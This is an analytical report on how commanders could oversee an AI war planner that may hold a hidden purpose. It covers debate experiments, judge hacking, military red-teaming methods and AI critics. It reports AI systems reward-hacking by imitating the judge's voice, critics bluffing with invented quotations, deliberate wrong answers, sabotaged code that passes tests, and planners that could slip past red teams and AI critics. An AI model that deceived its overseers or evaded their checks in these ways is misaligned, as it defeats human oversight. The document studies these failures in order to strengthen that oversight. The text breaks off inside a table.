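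Debate's 51.7 percent success rate is hardly better than guessing, because success means that the judge picks the correct side, and a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other three games, so the success rates don't show that debate is five times as safe as the other methods. A more hopeful finding is that stronger debaters were no better at misleading judges on the main set of questions, while stronger judges were better at finding the truth. The judges' ability therefore matters more than the debaters', and the judges are the part of the system that a staff can choose.

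The code game more closely resembles a plan with a hidden purpose. One model modified a program so that it passed its ordinary tests but gave a wrong output for one particular input, and another model inspected the program for anything suspicious. Stronger models succeeded more often, but only because more of their modified programs worked, and those that worked were no harder to detect than weaker models' working programs. However, the flaws were often obvious to people. These programs also contain a specific piece of code that doesn't belong, while a plan that gives casualties too little weight may have no such part.

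### Training debaters against a judge

In most of these experiments, the debaters had not been trained to win debates. Training gives a planner thousands of attempts to learn what convinces a particular judge, which might make it more honest or just more persuasive.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported an early gain in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), where training two debaters against each other raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the judge produced no such gain. To save compute, *debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training by generating many solutions and many critiques of each and checking which ones the judge favors. Adding a critic also improved accuracy in that setup, but making the critic more persuasive added little.

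The strongest evidence so far is from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that were in its favor, and training never used the correct answers. This setup invites reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the job. In the version without a critic, the solver began inserting remarks that imitated the judge's voice, and they appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and it ruled in the solver's favor more often even as the solver's accuracy fell.

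In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of verdicts the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver reached 74.7 percent accuracy and stayed near it. Without a critic, the solver peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but the later stability matters more, because people who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

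In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, which the judge found convincing whether or not they were true, and it soon won almost every debate. The researchers stopped this by limiting the critic to 150 words, though some errors take longer to explain. They think that without some such restriction, training will by default produce critics that fool the judge. In one version, they instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because training rewarded only attacks.

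Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Debate training might likewise give a commander better plans while making the objections to those plans worthless as a check.

Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions side by side, without a critic. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. Giving a commander two rival plans and no criticism of either could have the same weakness.

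They also made the judge much weaker by preventing it from reasoning at length. The critic then bluffed, inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the question. Allowing the solver one reply restored most of the lost accuracy. Elasky and colleagues had found replies useless, but their critics had never been trained to win and could agree with a correct solution. A reply is probably worth the time when the critic has learned to bluff and the staff can't check its claims.

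In a third test, they instructed the solver to give wrong answers on purpose. It did so at first, and once wrote that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught it to ignore the instruction. This is weak evidence that debate training could remove a hidden purpose, because an instruction is easier to override than an aim instilled by earlier training. The solver also recovered without a critic, so the debate may not have been necessary.

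Nobody fully understands why the critic helps. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* repeated the 2018 digit experiment with better comparisons. As the debaters became more capable, a fixed judge grew less accurate in consultancy but not in debate. But debate did barely better than averaging the same judge's verdicts over random sets of pixels. The critic seemed mainly to keep the other side from exploiting the judge, whereas in theory it should lead the judge to the decisive point. When the judges could also learn, debate and consultancy worked about equally well.

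### Judge hacking

The imitation of the judge's voice and the bluffing critic are examples of judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's predictable mistakes. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) treats this as a general danger. As Carro and colleagues summarize its argument, a judge who makes systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, so a good average score on ordinary questions is not enough. The judge must also do well on the worst questions that a debater can steer toward.

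A simple calculation shows why the average can mislead. Suppose a staff wrongly rejects 5 percent of true statements, and the planner's case depends on twelve sub-claims, all true. If the errors are independent, the chance that the staff would wrongly reject at least one of them is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

A dishonest rival that knows the staff's habits can win by picking a sub-claim the staff will misjudge, so a staff that is right 95 percent of the time would judge nearly half of these debates wrongly. With 1,728 sub-claims, the rival would have an 82 percent chance of finding one the staff would misjudge, even if the staff erred on only one in a thousand. A dishonest planner can also exploit such errors by putting its false step where the staff is likely to accept it.

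Asking people the same question again doesn't correct errors they make consistently. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* looks for debate rules that would reduce the problem these errors cause, and describes its solution as partial.

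Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries with varied members might help. If three officers each err 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. This benefit disappears if they share a mistaken assumption. Carro and colleagues' results with mixed panels offer some support for variety, but their debaters argued for fixed statements and weren't searching for the judges' weak points.

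A military staff may be easier for an AI planner to exploit than a panel of strangers, because the staff's doctrine and past decisions are on record and the planner may have trained on them. In the river example, the planner could do this without understanding the officers. If training had rewarded approval, and staffs had usually approved plans that mentioned protecting the crossing, its plans would mention this whether or not the strikes protected the crossing.

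### Deception Chess

In the experiments described so far, the judge read arguments and gave a verdict, but a commander has to act, often more than once, on advice from sources that may be unreliable. Deception Chess, an informal series of games organized on the online forum LessWrong, imitates this situation. A weak player gets advice from three stronger players. One is honest and the other two want the weak player to lose, but the weak player doesn't know which adviser is honest.

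In one game the weak player won despite putting a 70 percent probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser. This example is appealing for a staff that can't determine a planner's purpose, because the player evidently didn't need to identify the liars to choose good enough moves. The liars may also have contributed to the win. An adviser who recommends only bad moves is soon exposed, so a liar has to give mostly good advice and save the bad move for when it will do the most damage. A player who wins before then has benefited from the liar's good advice.

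But one game proves almost nothing. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a single win is consistent with a true success rate between 2.5 and 100 percent, and two wins out of two would raise the lower bound only to 16 percent. The wrong guess about the liar is even weaker evidence, because a player picking an adviser at random would be wrong two times in three. The result also depends on how strong the opponent was, how convincingly those two people lied, and how much the player could work out without advice.

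Suggestions are also easier to judge in chess than in military planning. The player can see the whole board and test a suggestion by thinking a few moves ahead, and the game ends with a clear result. The staff at the river can't see the enemy's reserve and will never find out how the plan they didn't choose would have gone.

### The commander as judge

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could score the judges. A test can confirm that a program is correct, but no test can confirm that the division should wait nine days. That decision depends partly on how the commander values time and lives, and several plans may be acceptable. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning on such questions.

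Their judge had a related difficulty, which a military staff would share. It had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning, so a critic could find a faulty step without showing that the answer was wrong. For example, a rival may show that the planner overrated the reserve's speed, but waiting could still be right for some other reason.

In many of the experiments, the researchers also assigned the sides so that exactly one debater defended the truth. The judge only had to decide which debater was more credible, but a commander can't assume that either planner is right. Elasky and colleagues' format is more realistic here because the critic could agree and both sides could be wrong. The gains also depended more on the judge's willingness to check in this format than in the others.

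However, checking only part of a case may not be safe. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports an experiment in which an honest and a dishonest debater argued before a weaker judge. It found that a limited ability to check facts can leave the judge worse off. One possible reason is that a dishonest debater can be accurate about whatever the judge is able to check and lie about the rest. If the staff can verify claims about bridges and fuel but not about the enemy's intentions, a planner's perfect record on bridges and fuel is no reason to trust what it says about the enemy.

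Officers also know far more about river crossings than Carro and colleagues' participants knew about their topics. That knowledge should make officers better at spotting false claims, but it may also make them surer of their first opinion. Participants who began with less confidence gained slightly more from debate, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

None of the experiments gave a judge a real military plan, or any plan whose hidden purpose came from training. The closest substitutes were the solver told to give wrong answers and the programs with concealed functions. In both cases, the judge had to find a wrong answer or a suspicious piece of code, not infer what a planner was trying to achieve.

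An army could still test its own staff before relying on a debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend finding out beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge alone and whether the judge will check the critic's claims. Officers could assess plans from old exercises, some with known flaws, judging one set without a rival planner's criticism and then a different set with it. They would need about 150 plans in each set to detect an improvement from 60 to 75 percent correct with reasonable reliability. That is a lot of work for a headquarters, but much less than it would take to learn the same thing from real operations.

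## How military red teams challenge a plan, and how well it works

A headquarters without a rival planner can still give a plan to a red team, a few people whose job is to find fault with it. No training process rewards these people for fooling a judge, so bluffing is less of a worry than in a debate between AI systems. But people are slow, they find only the flaws they can think of, and a commander can ignore their findings.

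The *Red Teaming Handbook* comes from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, where the US Army used to train its red teams. It starts from the idea that people and organizations "court failure in predictable ways". They agree with the boss, settle for the first explanation that fits, and assume that the enemy thinks as they do. Kardos and Dexter (2017), in *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming*, from Australia's defense science agency, also present red teaming as a remedy for human bias. An AI planner may have quite different faults, but most of the methods are applied to the written plan, so a staff can try them whether a person or an AI wrote it.

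### Testing the assumptions

A planning assumption is something the staff doesn't know but has to treat as true in order to keep planning. The school taught a four-step check of these assumptions. The team writes down the reasoning behind the plan, lists every premise the plan needs, including those nobody has stated, and asks why each one must be true. It then keeps only the premises the plan would fail without and works out what information would show each to be false. The staff can investigate a doubtful premise or write a branch plan, an alternative to use if the premise turns out to be wrong.

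In 1999, NATO's leaders assumed that Slobodan Milosevic, the president of Yugoslavia, would give in after a few air strikes, but the bombing lasted 78 days. Planners of the 2003 invasion of Iraq assumed that Iraqi institutions and infrastructure would still be working when American troops arrived, but they all stopped working at the same time when the regime fell. "We had the wrong assumptions and therefore we had the wrong plan," said Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the Army's V Corps in the invasion.

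In the river example, the AI planner's stated assumptions cover how fast the enemy reserve can move, how long the crossing takes and what nine days of strikes will do. A red team would look for the unstated ones, such as that the enemy won't send more troops to the river in those nine days, that the weather will allow the strikes, and that the water won't rise. The team can find these without understanding the planner's simulations, because any plan that waits nine days depends on them.

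The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies also taught its students to separate descriptive assumptions, about how the world is, from value assumptions, which are unstated preferences for one good over another. A hidden purpose would be a value assumption. The red team might write, "This plan assumes that destroying the reserve is worth nine days and some of our own soldiers." The commander could reject that trade without knowing where the planner's preference came from. But the red team would miss the trade if it checked only descriptive assumptions, such as those about roads and rivers.

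The school suggested going through a long plan task by task, noting what each task depends on and counting how often each dependency comes up. One that appears in 15 of 20 tasks deserves attention. Counting suits an opaque plan because it requires only the written orders. However, the count doesn't measure how bad each failure would be, and the school warned that on its charts starting a civil war and running out of fuel would each get one arrow. Wallace's experience suggests that counting may also miss when several assumptions that look separate on a list all depend on one thing, such as the survival of a government.

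### Arguing the other side

A devil's advocate takes a view that everyone shares and builds the best possible case for its opposite. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where Pope Sixtus V created the office in 1587 so that someone would argue against each candidate for sainthood.

The advocate at the river would have to argue that the division will lose more soldiers by waiting nine days than by crossing now. The advocate starts with the evidence the staff already has. If the same photographs of the reserve support both cases about equally well, they were never a good reason to wait. The advocate then looks for new evidence, such as signs that the enemy is laying mines on the far bank and needs another week to finish.

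The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) advises rotating the role of devil's advocate among people who had little to do with writing the plan. It also warns that a token advocate can do harm by making the staff more confident in a plan that nobody has really tested. A commander who already trusts the AI planner could easily treat the advocate as a formality.

In a Team A/Team B exercise, each team builds the strongest case for one of two competing views. The teams present their assumptions and evidence, then question each other in front of an independent jury of colleagues, who may also ask questions. This is close to the debate between AI planners, but with people in every role. The jury can recommend what to find out next instead of naming a winner. The school also liked to have people argue for the side they disagreed with, which is supposed to make them aware of their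 own habits of thought. Because the method takes a lot of time and staff, the school reserved it for long-running disputes and decisions with large consequences.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein invented the premortem, in which a team assumes that the plan has already failed and asks why. Members first spend a few minutes writing down reasons individually. They then take turns giving one reason at a time, with no comments or eye-rolling, until the lists run out. Afterwards, the planners change the plan to deal with the most serious reasons. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies allowed at most 30 minutes for the premortem and scheduled it just before the wargame.

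One officer at the river might write that the enemy used the nine days to mine the far bank, and another that the reserve scattered into the woods and survived the strikes. A third might write that the crossing succeeded but the division lost far more soldiers than necessary, because the strikes went on long after the reserve had stopped mattering.

A premortem can easily miss the problem the third officer noticed, because the team usually explains why the plan failed, and a plan with a hidden purpose may succeed at everything written in it. A red team could instead imagine that, a year later, an inquiry has found that the planner was pursuing enemy losses all along, and ask what in the plan should have given this away. A team asked this will find something suspicious in any plan, so the staff would have to include a few plans it knows to be sound, without telling the team, and see whether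 the team's lists for those are any shorter.

### Competing explanations and possible deception

Analysis of competing hypotheses, a method from intelligence work, is meant to stop analysts from collecting evidence for their favorite explanation. The team lists all the explanations it can think of across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. Inconsistencies count most because the aim is to eliminate explanations. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the team choose among them.

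The table below does this for the river, with a few invented findings. The honest mistake in this example is a wrong figure for the reserve's speed.

| Evidence | The wait is sound | Honest mistake | Hidden purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan has nine days of strikes | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The reserve's road is under water | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Strikes continue after the reserve is too weak to interfere | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
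| Told about the road, the planner keeps the nine days and gives a new reason | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Inconsistencies | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The hidden purpose scores far better than the other explanations, but so would any other aim invented to fit the plan's oddities. The tally also leaves out how likely each explanation was at the start, and the staff thought a hidden purpose very unlikely.

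The result also depends on how the columns are worded. If the honest mistake were worded as "the planner overrates everything about the reserve", it would also explain the extra strikes. It might explain the new reason too, in which case the two columns would tie.

The most useful step of the method here is when analysts ask what they would expect to see if an explanation were true. If the planner drops the strikes once the reserve is two weeks' march away, analysts can record the first inconsistency in the last column.

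The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies also had a checklist for detecting deception by a foreign enemy. Analysts ask whether the suspect has the motive, opportunity and means to deceive them, whether it has done so before, whether it could manipulate their sources, and what a close look at the evidence shows. With an AI planner, the staff would assess motive by asking what its training rewarded. The question about sources may be the most valuable. If the staff's only estimate of the reserve's speed comes from the planner's simulations, the planner controls the source, and the staff should get the figure somewhere else.

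The school admitted that once analysts accept that they may be the target of deception, they have reason to doubt every piece of evidence and can end up unable to conclude anything. A staff can limit this doubt by relying on facts that the planner could not influence, such as a pilot's photograph of the road.

### Playing the enemy

The school recommended staffing red cells with people who know the enemy's language and culture, and had them write memos in the first person as the enemy leader. An officer playing the commander of the enemy's reserve might write, "They have bombed me for three days, so they mean to cross here. I will move at night and leave decoys." This guards against mirror-imaging, the habit of expecting an enemy to want what one's own side would want.

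Red cells often play in wargames, in which each side moves and the other responds. Gerber (2026) explains in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* why a wargame can't replace a red team. A wargame tests a plan against what the enemy might do and exposes weaknesses in how the force would carry it out. But a plan can do well in a wargame even if the assumptions behind it are false, and the red team's job is to test those assumptions.

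Suppose that in the river example the umpires take the reserve's speed from the AI planner's figures. In the game, the reserve reaches the bank in a day, as the planner predicted, and the division that crosses loses. The game has only repeated one of the plan's assumptions, though the result seems to confirm the plan and makes those who argued for crossing look wrong. A red team should check the game's numbers before play begins.

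The red team can also help to run the wargame. In Armed Forces Journal's *A better way to use red teams*, red team members join the planners from the start and begin to withdraw as the wargame approaches. They then make sure the red cell understands the plan without learning details that would spoil the test. A 2023 essay in *The Forge*, from the Australian staff college, cites British guidance that wargames are only as good as their players and not predictive enough to rely on alone.

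### A school opens and closes

The U.S. Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004, after the planning failures in Iraq. Within a decade, many combatant commands (the headquarters that run American operations in each region) were using its methods.

In May 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff published Joint Doctrine Note 1-16 on red teams, which is guidance rather than an order. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, the note calls for red teams to be independent of the main planners and "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff, with different people approving their work. A later edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* (Joint Publication 5-0), the main American manual on military planning, added an appendix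 on red teams.

By then the practice was losing support. The Army withdrew its $2.5 million in funding for the school, which closed in 2021 without a successor. Gerber reports that many commands kept the red cells that play the enemy but gave up the standing teams that questioned their own side's reasoning. Those standing teams are the ones a commander worried about a hidden purpose would need.

In the same year, the third edition of Britain's handbook moved away from separate red teams, which take time and people that a busy headquarters may not have, and toward a "red team mindset". Ordinary planners are meant to use quick versions of the methods on their own work every day. The UK Ministry of Defence still describes formal teams for harder problems, ideally with six members and a mix of subject experts and clever outsiders. It says that each team needs a senior sponsor who will act on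 its findings.

In 2026 two writers called for the United States to restore the practice. In *Maximize Your Returns*, Oren (2026) wants the Army to reopen its school and put trained people in units as small as battalions, which have about 600 soldiers. Oren found 61 mentions of red teams in the Marines' planning manual, ten in the Army's, which has more than 400 pages, and two paragraphs on them in the Air Force's. Staffing is a better sign of interest than these crude counts, and in September 2024 the whole Army, including its reserves, had only 235 positions for trained red-team members. Oren also finds that most red teams now sit inside intelligence sections, which the 2016 note advised against.

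Gerber doubts that every command needs a permanent team. Gerber's most important proposal would require commanders to hear the red team's findings and planners to write down why they set any aside. A similar rule has required American intelligence analysts to state their main assumptions and give credible alternatives since 2015. Gerber would also teach every planner to test assumptions and to repeat the test each time a plan comes up for review. The training could take as little as two hours for beginners.

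Neither writer offers much evidence that red teams improve plans. Oren credits them with the deception that protected the Normandy landings and, citing a retired general, with helping the American invasion of Panama in 1989. But both operations might have succeeded without red teams. Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015), the best-known book on the subject, has a similar problem. It contrasts the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, which red teams examined at length, with the 1998 bombing of a medicine factory in Sudan, which no red team examined. The Strategy Bridge's *Advocatus Diaboli*, a review by an Army officer, observes that Zenko uses his cases more to argue for red teaming than to test it.

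### What became of the warnings

Gerber served on Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013. The command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power after the NATO mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team questioned both assumptions. The planners conceded that the red team might be right but changed almost nothing. There was no process for writing an alternative plan without an order, planners gained nothing by making the work more complicated, and no rule required anyone to show the alternatives to decision-makers.

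The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and Assad held on until December 2024. Both of the team's doubts look wise now, but they were worded so cautiously that they were unlikely to be wrong. The team had said only that Afghan forces might not be capable and that Assad could last longer than expected. The case is therefore better evidence about what happens to warnings than about how accurate they are.

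Millennium Challenge 2002 was an exercise costing about $250 million that tested new ideas about how American forces would fight. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the mock enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, then attacked first with missiles and small boats and sank much of the American fleet, including an aircraft carrier. The organizers refloated the ships, restricted what the enemy could do and continued the exercise. Van Riper gave up his command in protest.

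The organizers had a reasonable excuse for starting again, because thousands of troops were waiting to train and a war that ended on the second day would have taught them little. But they then presented the results as support for the new ideas, even though a red cell that has to lose can't test them. A wargame would have the same flaw if the umpires corrected the enemy reserve whenever it did something the AI planner hadn't predicted.

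The Team B exercise of 1976 went wrong in a different way. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts see the secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and write a rival to the agency's estimate. The organizers of its best-known panel chose people who already took a darker view of Soviet intentions, and that panel concluded that the agency had badly underestimated the threat. Several of the panel's estimates were far too high. For example, it expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that. When the panel found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the system might already be in use but hidden.

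A staff hunting for a hidden purpose could easily reason in the same way. It could take needless strikes in the plan as proof that the planner has the wrong aim, and their absence as proof that the planner is concealing its aim. A red team should have to say, before it looks at the plan, what would persuade it that the planner has no hidden purpose.

Israel's military created its devil's-advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973, when its intelligence service had been too sure that no war was coming. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites an Israeli television report that the unit's head warned four times in the three weeks before October 7, 2023, that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings were letters to all the senior decision-makers. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s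 October 7 Intelligence Failures*, senior officials ignored both written assessments. The unit had by then shrunk to a handful of people, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) adds that the military had also lowered the rank of its commander. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israeli military inquiries blamed a failure at every level to consider a possible mass invasion by Hamas.

People learn to discount a unit whose job is to disagree, sometimes with good reason. Suppose one plan in five has a serious flaw, and a red team objects to 80 percent of the flawed plans. If it also objects to 60 percent of the sound ones, a plan it objects to has a 25 percent chance of being flawed, up from 20 percent before the review. If it objects to only 20 percent of the sound ones, that chance is 50 percent. A red team that wants commanders to listen has to approve some plans, and someone should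 keep a record of how its past objections turned out.

### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested several of these methods in controlled experiments, mostly with students and never on a real war plan.

In a typical experiment on devil's advocacy, people read about a business problem and an expert's recommendation. Some also read a critique of the recommendation, while others read a counter-plan built on opposite assumptions, a method called dialectical inquiry. In a 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert's advice alone, but dialectical inquiry did not reliably do so. These results modestly support giving the commander a critic rather than a second plan, at least for problems that students can solve in a laboratory.

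Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found in 1986 that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations than groups that looked for consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to work together again. This matters for a military staff, which has to keep working together after the argument and carry out the plan.

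In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which someone argued the same position because the experimenters had openly assigned it. Sincere dissent led the others to think of more and better solutions. In a related experiment that year, sincere dissent outperformed three kinds of assigned advocate, including one who really held the assigned view.

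Most red team members are assigned to dissent, as is a rival planner trained to object. A sincere dissenter is better, so the staff at the river should put on its red team the member who remembers what training rewarded and really does suspect the planner. But Team B consisted of sincere dissenters too, so the red team also needs members who haven't made up their minds.

Writers on the premortem often cite a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people explained events that were past or future, and certain or uncertain. People gave more reasons, and more specific ones, when the event was certain. Looking back from an imagined future made little difference by itself. The researchers counted reasons but didn't test whether they were correct, which they couldn't have done for imaginary events. The experiments therefore don't support these writers' frequent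 claim that the premortem makes people 30 percent better at identifying the reasons for an outcome.

Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic and assigned them at random to one of five groups. One group did a premortem, one listed only the plan's weaknesses, one listed strengths and weaknesses, one wrote a free critique, and one did none of these. All four exercises reduced confidence in the plan, the premortem most.

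Lowering confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, as planners often do. But the experiment didn't measure whether the plan would have worked, so it can't show that the lower confidence was more accurate. Even if the nine-day wait is the safest way across the river, a premortem will probably make the staff doubt it. The commander should give more weight to the list of reasons than to how worried everybody feels afterwards.

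The results for competing hypotheses are the most discouraging. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel reported an experiment in which 50 working intelligence analysts judged which of several explanations best fitted a set of evidence. Some were assigned to use the method, which intelligence agencies had been teaching for many years, and the rest worked as they liked. Analysts trained in the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, favoring evidence for what one already believes, was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. A table like the one for the river may still help a team see what it has overlooked, but the team shouldn't base its decision on the column totals.

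### When the planner can't explain and may not share the aim

Red teams normally work with planners who can explain their plans and who want what the commander wants. An AI planner may be unable to explain its plan, or may have a hidden purpose that differs from the commander's. Red-team methods handle these two problems differently.

The lack of an explanation hurts the assumption check most. The first step of the check is to write down the reasoning behind the plan, but for an opaque plan nobody has more than a summary, which may not give the real reasoning. A human planner can save the red team days of work by saying, "I assumed the road was open." The team can still list what the plan needs to succeed, as it did with the weather and the water level. It can also rerun the AI planner with one fact changed as often as it likes, which would exhaust a human staff. If the nine days stay the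 same whatever speed the staff gives the reserve, the reserve's speed wasn't the reason for them.

Premortems and devil's advocacy lose less of their value when the planner is an opaque AI, because they rely on officers' own experience of how operations go wrong, not on the planner's answers. They can reveal failures that officers have seen before or can imagine, but they won't reveal a flaw that lies in some pattern across thousands of simulated battles. They may also lead officers to reject a plan that is better than any they would have thought of.

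The British idea of a red team mindset, in which planners criticize their own work, suffers more from the loss of a shared aim. It suits honest people with blind spots. A planner with a hidden purpose would judge the plan by the wrong standard, and might sincerely report, if an AI can be sincere, that the plan is excellent. A separate team, the older arrangement, is much safer for an opaque plan. The independence that the 2016 note insists on must now also cover the red team's information, because a team that gets all its maps, estimates and summaries through the AI planner's software isn't independent of the planner.

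A red cell is of little help in finding a planner's hidden purpose, because the enemy commander it plays doesn't care why the division is waiting. Of these methods, only checking for deception starts by doubting the other party's aim. Its questions about past behavior are hard to answer when the planner is new and has no record, or has changed since its last update.

Some of the school's advice is about how people discuss a plan, and it applies almost unchanged to plans made by AI. Officers write down their views before discussing them, the senior officer speaks last, and junior officers can object safely on unsigned cards. These habits protect a staff against deferring to its commander, and they may also protect it against deferring to a machine with an impressive record. A captain who thinks the nine days are absurd may hesitate to say so when a colonel trusts the 10,000 simulations behind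 the plan.

A red team also has to consider who receives its findings. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies wanted its graduates to help planners improve their plan quietly and take no credit. This is good advice when the planners are colleagues, but if an AI planner has a hidden purpose, repeatedly sending it objections and asking for a new version in effect selects for plans whose purpose the red team can't see. A later version may drop the strikes that looked needless and reach the same enemy losses by a less obvious route. The red team should therefore report to the commander first. It should also withhold some objections from the planner, then check whether the flaws behind them have disappeared along with the ones it mentioned.

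## Red teams that use AI to question and attack a plan

A red team of six people may need a day to read a long plan, while an AI model can read it in minutes for less than a dollar. Whether the model improves the review depends on what the team asks it to do. Most tests of AI critics have used computer programs, court filings or scientific papers rather than war plans. Like war plans, these can contain many claims that depend on one another, but the experimenters usually knew where at least some of the flaws were.

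### Listing assumptions

AI is good at the clerical part of this job, such as listing what each task in a plan depends on. The closest measured example comes from the courts. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for debt cases in which the defendant never responded. It compares about 55 pages of filings with seven legal requirements and quotes the passage behind each finding. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. The gains were largest for requirements that took a lot of searching. A red team could use a similar tool to find every order that depends on the bridging column, then check each finding against the quoted lines.

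Lawyers had written those requirements beforehand, but no one has written a list of a plan's unstated assumptions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported every measure the researchers took, and no system flagged the omission. The equivalent at the river would be a plan that doesn't say what to do if the enemy reserve withdraws.

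Detailed instructions help an AI find errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Claude Code, a software agent from Anthropic, found 29 percent of the astrophysics errors when told in one sentence to write a referee's report, and 61 percent when given long instructions on what to check. A red team should therefore give its AI a list of what every plan ought to contain, and have officers look for whatever the list leaves out.

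### Writing objections

OpenAI ran two of the early experiments on AI critics. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticize summaries, including some that people had written to mislead. Readers who saw the model's critiques found the intended flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for readers working alone. About the same share of their critiques were valid with help (71 percent) as without it (73 percent). Of these tests, this one is the most relevant to finding a hidden purpose, because it used deliberately misleading text. But unlike the summaries and the altered programs in the code game, a plan may not contain a specific flaw to find.

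Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model can sometimes tell that an answer is flawed without being able to say what the flaw is. A red team could ask its AI to rate the plan overall as well as list objections, and look harder at a plan that gets a low rating but few objections.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested AI critics on computer code. The critics caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who took a median of about 50 minutes per example. The critics also reported more bugs that didn't exist, and those that found the most real bugs tended to report the most false ones. Reviewers who started from the AI's list caught about as many bugs as the AI did alone and reported fewer false ones.

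The 2026 results are better but uneven. In Zubeldia and colleagues' tests, the best system found 71 percent of the planted errors in astrophysics and 81 percent in machine learning. Three leading models given the same one-sentence instruction differed by about 50 percentage points, so a staff can't assume that all models are equally good critics.

Some of the errors were false statements about what another paper had found. Claude Code could have looked up the cited papers but never did. A system that had to read them caught 47 percent of these errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27 percent. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature, the reading made no clear difference. No model will know much beforehand about a particular flooded road, so an AI critic of a military plan should have to read the reconnaissance report before it comments on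 the road.

Human reviewers also miss flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. A red team looking only for flaws should do better, since conference reviewers have much else to judge. But as in a debate, an AI critic will add little unless it is better than the officers at telling sound points from flawed ones.

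A planner might also produce text that misleads the critic. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that AI review systems, including the one that detected the most errors in its tests, often failed when someone deliberately tried to manipulate them. A planner whose training rewarded approval could learn phrases that mislead the critic. The red team could withhold the planner's explanation and give the critic only the orders, times and places.

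### What false alarms cost

Suppose a plan has 40 points that could be wrong, and two of them are. An AI critic flags 80 percent of real flaws and 15 percent of sound points. On average it raises 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 true objections and 38 × 0.15 = 5.7 false ones. The red team then has about seven objections to check, and nearly four in five are false even though the critic flags only 15 percent of sound points.

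If each check takes half an hour, the team needs a little under four hours, compared with 20 hours to check all 40 points. The critic saves the team just over 16 hours, but has a 36 percent chance of missing at least one of the two flaws.

A second critic with the same error rates gives the team a choice. The figures below assume that the two critics err independently, which they won't if they share blind spots.

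| The team checks a point if | True objections | False objections | Hours of checking |
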